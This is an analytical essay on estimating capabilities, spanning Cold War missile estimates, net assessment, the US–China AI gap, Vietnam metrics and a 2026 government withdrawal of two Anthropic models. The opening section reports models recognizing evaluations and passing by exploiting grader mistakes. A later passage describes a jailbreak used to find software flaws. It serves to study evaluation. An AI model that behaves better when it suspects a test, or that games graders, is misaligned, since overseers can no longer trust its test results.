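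A test can make a model look more or less capable than it would be in real use. The network in Kimi K3's test had no defenders, which probably made the attack easier than a real one, but a determined criminal might spend longer on the software around the model than the testers did. The gap is easier to see in programming, because people can inspect the finished work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an early-2025 model 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of them, but none of its work was ready to use without changes. The problems included missing tests and poor formatting, which the automatic grader did not check.

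Models can also recognize tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 conversations and asked which were tests. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that, in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

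When a model suspects it is being tested, testers learn less from the run unless they can rule out that the suspicion changed its behavior. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs. If all the runs are informative, its true rate of harmful behavior is probably below 0.3 percent. If it suspected a test in 900 of them and might have behaved better as a result, only the other 100 are informative, and the rate could be as high as 3 percent. Even those 100 may be unrepresentative, because something in them made the situation look real.

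### Checks that nuclear planners never had

Testers can check a result by running the AI model again with new, unpublished questions, or by changing a single detail that might reveal that it is a test. If the score or behavior changes sharply, the first result depended on something other than the ability they wanted to measure. The check covers only the version they tested, and developers often replace a model within months.

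A second team can check for weak elicitation by spending ten times as much effort on the same tasks. If the score rises from 20 to 50 percent, the first test greatly understated what the model could do. If it rises only to 22 percent, the testers may be near the limit, although someone could soon invent a better method. Officials should therefore see how the score changes with effort as well as the final score.

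Testers can also audit the record of what a model did and correct its score if it passed by exploiting a mistake in the grading program or failed because a tool crashed. But for long tasks, people can read only a sample of the record, and what a model writes about its reasoning may leave out something that affected its behavior.

For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent of mock air combat is a simulated network with human defenders who can notice the intrusion and change their tactics. Pilots learned to evade the new missile, which suggests that defenders who adapt could change the result a great deal. Such a test would be a good investment for any government that wants to predict real break-ins, although the defenders would know they were in an exercise.

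The strongest check is to compare predictions with real incidents. Before a model's release, an agency could write down how many successful attacks it expects on small companies over the next six months, then compare the forecast with reports from insurers and police. Over several releases, the agency could learn which tests predict harm and drop the rest. The comparison would be rough, because many victims never report an attack, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a public warning may prevent the predicted attacks.

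Past incidents are weak evidence about catastrophes that have not happened. If disasters strike at random at a constant rate, three years without one still leaves a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about one a year. The rate is unlikely to stay constant while models improve, so even that limit may not hold for the next model. Even an agency with an excellent record of predicting fraud and small break-ins would have to judge the risk of an attack on the power grid much as RAND judged the risk of nuclear war, by working out the steps and testing the few that it can.

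## What goes wrong when a government estimates a rival's strength?

In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready to fire by mid-1961 at the latest. Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. In September 1961, the agencies put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. They later made the opposite mistake and expected too few missiles. Governments now estimate how far China trails the United States in AI, and they could repeat most of these errors.

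### The missile gap

The missile gap scare began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) traces the forecasts that followed, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows how much the agencies disagreed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet force expected around mid-1961 |
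|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, or about 50 (Air Force) |

The August 1960 estimate, now public as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, shows how little the agencies knew. They had not identified any launch sites outside the test ranges or any troops training to use the missiles. They drew up three possible Soviet programs, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and each agency picked the one it found most likely.

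John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. According to the CIA history, the estimates contributed to the scare, but it was mainly due to Soviet successes and the way people used the figures in public. People compared what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build.

Aerial and satellite photography settled most of the argument, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the new estimate that the agencies issued that September. They had found five confirmed or possible missile complexes, including two in places nobody had suspected, and had found nothing at many suspected sites. They concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their powerful but cumbersome first missiles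 and wait for a smaller model. Even their estimate of 10 to 25 launchers later proved somewhat high.

### Five causes of the error

The most obvious cause was missing data. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 that separated what the agencies knew from what they were guessing. They had tracked test flights of a Soviet missile and could estimate its range, accuracy and warhead fairly well. Their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he gave them because the missile was too important to leave out of American defense plans.

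The estimators also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were none. This is true, but an unsuccessful search still tells an analyst something. Suppose photographs cover a share *c* of the places where sites could be, and analysts would recognize any site they saw. The chance that they miss all of *k* sites is

(1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With eight launchers at each site, a force of about 150 launchers needs 19 sites and one of 24 needs three. If the photographs cover only 10 percent of the likely places, analysts would miss all 19 sites about 14 percent of the time and all three about 73 percent of the time. If the photographs show no sites, someone who had thought the two forces equally likely should give the large one about a 16 percent chance.

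The Army's intelligence chief made a similar argument, without the arithmetic, in a dissent to the August 1960 estimate. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His case was weaker than the formula suggests, because nobody was yet sure what a Soviet missile site looked like.

Analysts also treated what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it would build. The 1957 figure of 500 missiles was an estimate of capacity. By 1960 the agencies forecast a probable force, but they still inferred it partly from Soviet industrial ability and from how useful the missiles would be. They had recently made the same mistake with aircraft. In 1955 they expected nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*. They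 later estimated the mid-1960 force at 135, including tankers.

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, made it seem natural to infer Soviet intentions from Soviet capacity. Americans feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor and, in the Soviet position, would have wanted a large intercontinental force. Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and worried more about Europe. The September 1961 estimate put the Soviet medium-range force, most of it within reach of Europe, at 250 to 300 launchers, about the same as the estimate before the new photographs. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and came closer on intercontinental missiles, so missing data cannot explain the whole error.

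Some of the excess came from worst-case planning. The Army's intelligence chief believed that at the start of 1960 the Soviet Union could fire only a few missiles in an emergency, probably from test facilities. He still thought it "prudent to assume" for planning purposes that the Soviet Union had an operational force. It is reasonable to hold both views. An air force with unprotected bases may want to prepare for 150 missiles while believing there are probably 20. But if officials see only the planning figure, they can't tell how likely the danger is or what they are giving up to meet it.

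The disagreement also suggests that institutional interests influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which flew the bombers and wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The estimates may still have been sincere, since officers who had spent their careers on strategic bombing may have expected Soviet officers to value it as much as they did. The lower estimates also don't prove that the Army and Navy had better analysts, because a low figure suited them and their estimate of 50 launchers was still at least twice the September count.

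### Team B

After the missile gap, analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that estimates in the 1960s failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces. Mirror-imaging could produce this error too. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the decade, thought a nuclear stalemate made superiority pointless and hoped Moscow would come to agree.

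By the mid-1970s, critics in Washington believed that the official estimates had become too mild. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let three panels of outsiders see the secret evidence and write their own assessments. Two dealt with the technical questions of air defense and missile accuracy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, on Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to this third panel.

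Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging. It argued that they focused too much on counting weapons and too little on what Soviet leaders wanted, which it believed was superiority. Team B had a point, since a Soviet general who had planned for nuclear war later said that Moscow "strove to achieve superiority", as The Strategy Bridge notes.

The team did much worse on weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one undetected. This repeated the reasoning behind the missile gap and was less excusable, because analysts now had fifteen years of satellite photographs. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976.

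Pipes and his supporters thought the exercise had forced the agencies to examine assumptions about Soviet aims that they had stopped noticing. Critics objected that the organizers had determined the result in advance by picking people known for their hard-line views, and that leaks had turned an analytical experiment into a political weapon. A rival team can reveal hidden assumptions, but a team chosen from one side of a debate will look for errors in only one direction. A fairer exercise would have added a panel that suspected the estimates were too high, and required every panel to make forecasts that could later be checked against photographs, such as the number of bombers.

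### Marshall's alternative

Andrew Marshall complained in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966) that most estimates were lists of troops and weapons, which show little about how one country's forces would do against another's. In 1940, the French and British had forces and equipment comparable to Germany's, but they lost quickly when Germany attacked.

Military power is always relative to a particular opponent, place and kind of war. Marshall doubted that it was transitive. Country A might be able to defeat B, and B to defeat C, while C could hold off A because A would have to fight across an ocean.

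As an example of a better measure, he described an attempt to map how far into Asia the United States and China could each supply a given number of military units over the existing roads, railways and ports. The line along which the two countries could supply equal forces was surprisingly deep in the continent, even near India's northern border. Anyone who looked only at the size of China's army, or its closeness to the fighting, would have missed this.

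Marshall also complained that analysts treated a rival government as one rational person. He and Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed after 1945, and found that the usual explanations, which deduced each weapon from Soviet doctrine, were substantially wrong. Soviet military journals were stagnant under Stalin, while the country was starting its atomic and missile programs. In the mid-1950s the journals were full of debate, but the forces changed little. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against relying on rockets, American analysts recorded his views as those of a conservative thinker, but Marshall thought the officer was mostly speaking for the tank forces.

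RAND saw the same problem in a planning game in which players designed American and Soviet forces. The players scrapped obsolete weapons faster, spent more on new ones and spent less on manpower than real governments did. Real armed forces keep old equipment, protect their budgets and choose from the few options that lower levels propose. Marshall concluded that forecasts more than four or five years ahead required an understanding of military bureaucracies that nobody yet had.

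His approach helps to explain the missile gap. Until 1960 the Soviet Ground Forces controlled the country's offensive missiles, and they had little interest in attacking America. An analyst who had asked which Soviet officers wanted intercontinental missiles might have expected the country to build fewer. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and a forecast based on the Ground Forces' interests would have become a poor guide once Moscow created a separate missile service.

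### Net assessment and its critics

Marshall developed these ideas into net assessment, a comparison of two rivals' strengths and weaknesses as they would interact. He became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in October 1973 (Schutte 2015, *Casting Net Assessment*) and ran it for more than four decades. Krepinevich, in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, describes the office's task as assessing the military competition with the Soviet Union, including trends and the areas where each side had an advantage.

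Systems analysts usually compare options for a decision, but Marshall wanted to diagnose the situation first. He looked especially for asymmetries, which analysts miss when they only count matching weapons. From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defense than on its own strategic offensive forces. An analyst who compared only bombers with bombers would see a weak Soviet force and miss this spending pattern. Marshall and his colleague James Schlesinger thought the United States could exploit the pattern, because new American bombers and missiles might lead Moscow to spend even more on defense and less on offensive weapons.

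The Strategy Bridge credits this strategy with helping the United States gain the advantage in the 1980s. The Soviet Union did keep air defense above 15 percent of its military spending. But it had spent heavily on air defense for decades, so it is hard to say how much of the later spending was a response to American weapons.

Net assessment is generally hard to evaluate because its best results are often explanations, which are harder to score than forecasts, and because much of the office's work was secret. Anyone studying a rival's bureaucracy also needs good information from inside a closed government, and can easily turn a few anecdotes into a theory of how that government behaves. Marshall thought useful models of such organizations were "not easy to come by".

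The office's political critics cared more about money. The Independent reported that Senator Chuck Grassley called it wasteful and ineffective, and said that closing it would save more than $20 million a year. CNAS (2025) answered that about a dozen people had anticipated the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge decades in advance. That is impressive if true, but a fair assessment would also include the warnings that did not come true.

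On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts canceled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The Pentagon said it would rebuild the office to fit the department's priorities, according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The *Office of Net Assessment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki says the Pentagon restored the office with a smaller budget, but that is weak evidence. The timing was unfortunate because American officials were starting to rely on estimates of China's AI that mostly compare one model with another.

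### How far behind is China in AI?

Kent's distinction between missile performance and missile numbers also applies to AI. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, so its abilities are fairly easy to measure. Outsiders know much less about Chinese companies' unreleased models, how many copies the companies could run, and what the Chinese military does with them.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind.

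| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |

The models look close on the first two tests partly because both get nearly everything right. Percentages exaggerate the contrast with the other tests. GPT-5.5's odds of answering a science question correctly are 2.7 times DeepSeek's, and its odds of solving a hacking puzzle are 5.2 times DeepSeek's. The larger gaps on unpublished tests could also mean that DeepSeek's developers had prepared their model for the well-known ones.

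CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private ones. But the figure weights five fields equally, so mathematics counts as much as hacking, and an official who cares mainly about one field would get a different estimate of the gap in months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

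Bias from institutional interests is as much a concern now as it was in 1960. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates". Chinese developers have the opposite interest. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. The best protection against such bias is a second tester with different incentives. British testers, like CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so CAISI is unlikely to have tilted that result.

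The British estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months is a range of results from different tests and models, not a margin of error. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when it was released, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on that test.

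The comparison is also between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. The two open models were Chinese, but a strong closed Chinese model would not narrow the gap, and an American company could narrow it immediately by publishing its model's weights.

Assessments of Kimi K3 varied the most. The day after its launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. A week later, the American and British institutes found the model far behind at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or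 training a model on a stronger model's output, may explain the difference. If so, Chinese developers might keep following closely without being able to take the lead. These results are consistent with one another, but neither "China has caught up" nor "China is far behind" summarizes them well.

### Unreleased models, computing power and armies

The best models may not be public. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and GPT-5.5, the best public American model in CAISI's table, scored 41. Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use, scored 57. Including it nearly doubles the American lead, from about 19 points to 36.

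A delay before release changes the gap in months too. If the public gap is *g* months, and American and Chinese developers hold finished models back for *u* and *c* months, then

gap between finished models = *g* + *u* − *c*

If the public gap is six months, the American delay *u* is three months and the Chinese delay *c* is one month, the real gap is eight months. If the two delays are swapped, it is four. American officials can ask their own companies about *u*, but intelligence agencies have to estimate *c*. Assuming that Chinese companies release models as soon as they finish them would be a new form of mirror-imaging if American companies did the same, and wishful thinking if they didn't.

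The United States has a bigger lead in computing power. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent. If computing power in both countries quadrupled every year, a fivefold lead would equal about 14 months of growth (ln 5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.16 years). But computing power is an input, like the industrial capacity that misled analysts in the 1950s. A country can waste it, rent it abroad or use it more efficiently than its rival.

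Cost also matters because it affects how widely a model can be used. In the British tests, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek had failed through bad luck, but not if it lacked a skill that one of the steps required.

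Military adoption is the hardest to estimate and may matter most in a war. An army with an older model in every headquarters could get more from AI than one with a better model stuck in a procurement dispute. Segal sees China's close ties between companies and the military as an advantage, and contrasts them with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Segal may be right, but Marshall would have wanted to know how lower-ranking officers use the software. Chinese officers may distrust software they did not choose, or report successful trials because their superiors expect success.

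The next table gives an observation that could correct each estimate. For the private measures, officials may need intelligence to make it.

| Measure | Estimate | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models, several fields | China about 8 months behind in April 2026, about 6 in June | Results on new, unpublished tasks from testers outside both governments |
| Hacking, open against closed models | 4 to 7 months | Longer attacks on defended networks, with more effort spent on the open models |
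| Front-end coding | No gap in July 2026 | Blind reviews of finished websites by the people who must maintain them |
| Unreleased models | Unknown | Dates when developers in each country finished training |
| Computing power | United States ahead by about 5 to 1 in May 2025 | Chip deliveries, power use at data centers, and computing rented abroad |
| Military adoption | No reliable public figure | Use in exercises, repeat orders, and whether units keep the software after a trial |

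A government needs evidence of a rival's intentions as well as its strength. In their 2025 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Most influential" could mean having the best model or having the models that most of the world uses. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set goals for spreading AI through industry and public services. American analysts who assume that Beijing mainly wants to win a race to the most capable model may therefore track the wrong measures. They could test this assumption by looking at who gets scarce chips. If the chips go mostly to a few laboratories training larger models, Beijing probably does care most about the frontier. If they go mostly to factories, hospitals and government offices, a small gap in test scores would be a poor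 guide to China's aims.

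## What happened when systems analysis entered Pentagon decisions?

In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, hired several of RAND's analysts. At RAND they had mostly advised the Air Force, but at the Pentagon they could question every service's budget requests. Charles Hitch became comptroller, in charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven, a young RAND economist, joined Hitch's staff and in 1965 became the first assistant secretary for systems analysis. Their work helped McNamara limit the nuclear arsenal, but critics blamed their methods for the misleading statistics of the Vietnam War.

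### Budgets organized by purpose

Before 1961 each service prepared its own budget, one year at a time, under headings such as personnel, procurement and construction. Nobody could easily tell the secretary what the country spent on deterring a nuclear attack, because missile submarines were in the Navy's budget and bombers in the Air Force's. The services also planned for different wars. Hitch recalled that the Army wanted months of supplies for a long war, while the Air Force expected a nuclear war lasting only days.

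Hitch introduced a program budget, which grouped forces by purpose. It put bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines into a single program, so officials could compare them. The budget also projected costs five years ahead, which made it harder for a service to win approval for an expensive weapon by asking for a small first payment.

Enthoven's office drafted memoranda for the president that compared the alternatives in each program. The services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, commented on the drafts, and McNamara decided. The analysts could not cancel a program themselves. Their influence came from McNamara's trust and from their freedom to ask how a service had arrived at a number.

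Pentagon analysts asked how the Soviet Union could have 175 divisions with an army of about two million, when the US Army needed nearly a million people for 16. That was about 11,000 people per Soviet division and 60,000 per American one. The analysts found that many Soviet divisions existed largely on paper and that the full-strength ones were much smaller than American divisions. They concluded that NATO and its opponents had roughly equal ground forces, although officials had long assumed that NATO was hopelessly outnumbered. The comparison showed that counting divisions was a bad way to measure the two sides' forces, though it could not predict who would win a war.

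The office also compared missiles. The next table gives ten-year costs from the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget. Minuteman missiles were based in fixed silos and Polaris missiles on submarines.

| Payload counted | Minuteman II, $ millions per 1,000 pounds | Polaris A-3, $ millions per 1,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| All missiles owned | 4.5 | 14.2 |
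| Missiles on alert and working | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Those that survive a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Those that survive a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

Minuteman cost about a third as much as Polaris per missile owned, but nearly twice as much per missile that survived a heavy attack. The air-base study had found a similar reversal with bombers. Minuteman was cheaper per surviving missile as long as more than about a fifth of its working missiles survived (6.2 / 31.8 ≈ 0.195), so the analysts knew which Soviet developments to watch. McNamara kept both missiles.

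In the same memorandum, McNamara rejected several of the Joint Chiefs' requests. They wanted to keep 53 percent of the bombers on alert, but he recommended 43 percent. This and other changes to bomber operations would save about $1 billion over five years. Such refusals made enemies, though American Heritage also attributes some of the hostility to the analysts' youth and occasional lack of tact.

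### How much destruction was enough?

McNamara's main standard for nuclear forces was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack on the United States. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his former colleague K. Wayne Smith explain that officials settled on a threshold of killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. The table shows the damage their office expected from different numbers of one-megaton warheads. The last column shows the additional deaths per additional warhead.

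| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Additional deaths per 100 more warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The first warheads would hit the largest cities, so each later one would do less damage. Doubling the number delivered from 800 to 1,600 would kill another 8 percent of the population and destroy almost no additional industry. This gave McNamara a strong argument against a much larger force.

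But the curve has no point at which the damage suddenly becomes sufficient. About 180 warheads would kill 20 percent of the population and 400 would kill 30 percent, so raising the standard by ten percentage points more than doubles the requirement. The table also could not show whether the prospect of losing 5 percent of their people would deter Soviet leaders, or whether they would risk losing 40 percent in a crisis. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, Enthoven and Smith called the level a "judgment" that McNamara made and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The level also changed over time. Arms Control Wonk (2011) reports that McNamara had first asked for 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry.

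The United States owned far more weapons than the standard required. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara estimated that 400 delivered weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Even if four-fifths of those weapons failed or never reached their targets, the rest would have been enough. Some of the surplus was a deliberate hedge against the Soviet Union building better missiles and a large missile defense at the same time.

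McNamara's choice of 1,000 Minuteman missiles was partly political. Arms Control Wonk quotes McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, who thought McNamara chose that number because Congress would accept it as large enough. Bundy did not think McNamara could show that the country needed that many. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. The analysis helped McNamara hold the number down, but he could have used it to argue for even fewer.

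In 1974 a later defense secretary, James Schlesinger, gave more weight to plans for limited nuclear strikes. He doubted that an enemy would believe a threat to destroy its cities in response to a small attack. The curve couldn't be used to resolve that doubt, because it measured only how much damage the United States could do.

### Counting bodies and rating hamlets

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so American officials relied on proxy measures, most famously the body count. From 1965 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and counting the dead was an obvious way to track this.

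Officers soon had reason to report high body counts, because their superiors judged them by the counts. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed the Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61 percent said the counts were often inflated.

The body count also affected how units fought. In a six-month operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Guerrillas carried away weapons when they could, but the ratio also suggested that many of the dead were civilians. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had killed 5,000 to 7,000 civilians. More accurate counting would not have prevented these deaths, because a unit could raise even an accurate body count by shooting people without checking who they were.

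The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was more sophisticated. Every month American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, half of them about security and half about development, such as schools and health care. A hamlet's overall grade was the average. If A is worth five points and E one, a hamlet with a D on every security indicator and a B on every development indicator would average three points, or a C, which officials counted as relatively secure.

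The advisers were also grading hamlets they were supposed to be improving. Many had dozens to grade and did not speak Vietnamese. In late 1967 officials cited the ratings as evidence that about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, the enemy attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet offensive. The ratings could still show broad trends, and they fell after the offensive. In 1970 the Americans redesigned the system so that advisers answered more factual questions and a computer calculated the grades. The advisers didn't know how much each answer counted, so they could not easily aim for a particular grade.

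Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

### Were the analysts to blame?

Many critics traced the statistics to McNamara. On a visit to Vietnam in 1962, he said that every quantitative measurement showed the United States was winning. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the error as one in which officials first measure whatever is easy to measure, then disregard the rest, then presume it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists.

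Enthoven and Smith replied that their office did not direct the war. It had no role in Vietnam before the summer of 1965, and afterwards it mostly dealt with how many troops and supplies to send. In their view, the war suffered from too little analysis. The military had no large, independent group to study which operations worked, the way Allied scientists had studied convoys.

In 1967 the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office studied a sample of the previous year's firefights in Vietnam and found that the enemy had usually started the shooting. If the enemy chose when to fight, it could also limit its losses by fighting less, so sending more Americans would not necessarily wear it down. Enthoven made this argument to McNamara in May 1967, when Westmoreland was asking for up to 200,000 more troops. The sample was small, but the argument challenged the strategy of wearing the enemy down, which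 a more careful body count could not have done.

This defense is stronger for the office than for McNamara, who had encouraged people throughout the government to justify themselves with numbers and had relied on some of those numbers in public. The defense also doesn't show that more analysis would have changed the outcome. President Johnson sent only part of the reinforcements but kept fighting a war of attrition.

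### The critics of systems analysis

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought analysts were making political decisions while claiming only to improve efficiency. In *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966), he argued that program budgeting was a political change because it moved power toward the people at the top who defined the programs. For instance, missile submarines compete with aircraft carriers for money if they are grouped with the rest of the Navy, but with bombers if the two are put in the same program.

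President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system in 1965. It worked badly in most of them, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. Wildavsky pointed out that the Pentagon could hire people with years of experience at RAND, while other agencies had nobody like them. An agency that assesses AI without experienced staff could expect similar trouble.

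The sociologist Ida Hoos examined civilian projects in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972). In the 1960s, California paid aerospace companies to study crime, transportation, waste and government information. Hoos argued that such companies knew little about these subjects and defined the problems to suit the techniques they were selling. Her criticism applies most strongly when the analyst also sells the solution. AI companies that write their own safety tests are in a similar position.

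Schlesinger was a colleague of the systems analysts at RAND when he warned, in *Uses and Abuses of Analysis* (1968), that officials would use studies to defend positions they already held. He still thought analysis improved decisions, partly because it forced people to argue about their assumptions.

Defenders answered that decisions without analysis would rest on intuition and bargaining among the services, which had their own biases. Psychologists have since provided some support for this. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas usually did as well or better. But people could make those predictions many times and check them, and nobody has a comparable record for nuclear strategy. Wildavsky's objection would apply even if analysis were always more accurate,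 because it concerns who chooses the goal.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for a small number of Project Glasswing's partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

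The assessment behind the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let them use Fable 5 to identify software flaws. As Herrera and Nolan explain in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond.

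The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a White House adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known.

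Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight of the other models Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one working exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift on those tasks. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and a test on easy flaws does not show what else the jailbreak could unlock. Officials could have found out by trying the jailbreak on flaws that weaker models could not exploit.

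A second concern was foreign access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source cited in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used it. This concern would better explain why the order applied to Mythos. A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to withdraw Mythos, which had fewer safeguards in the first place.

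The two concerns called for different remedies, but the Commerce Department's letter did not separate them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, without explaining which military use it feared. The department then applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

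No public document shows that officials compared the order with other options. The table illustrates what Enthoven's office might have asked for.

| Option | What it would do | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
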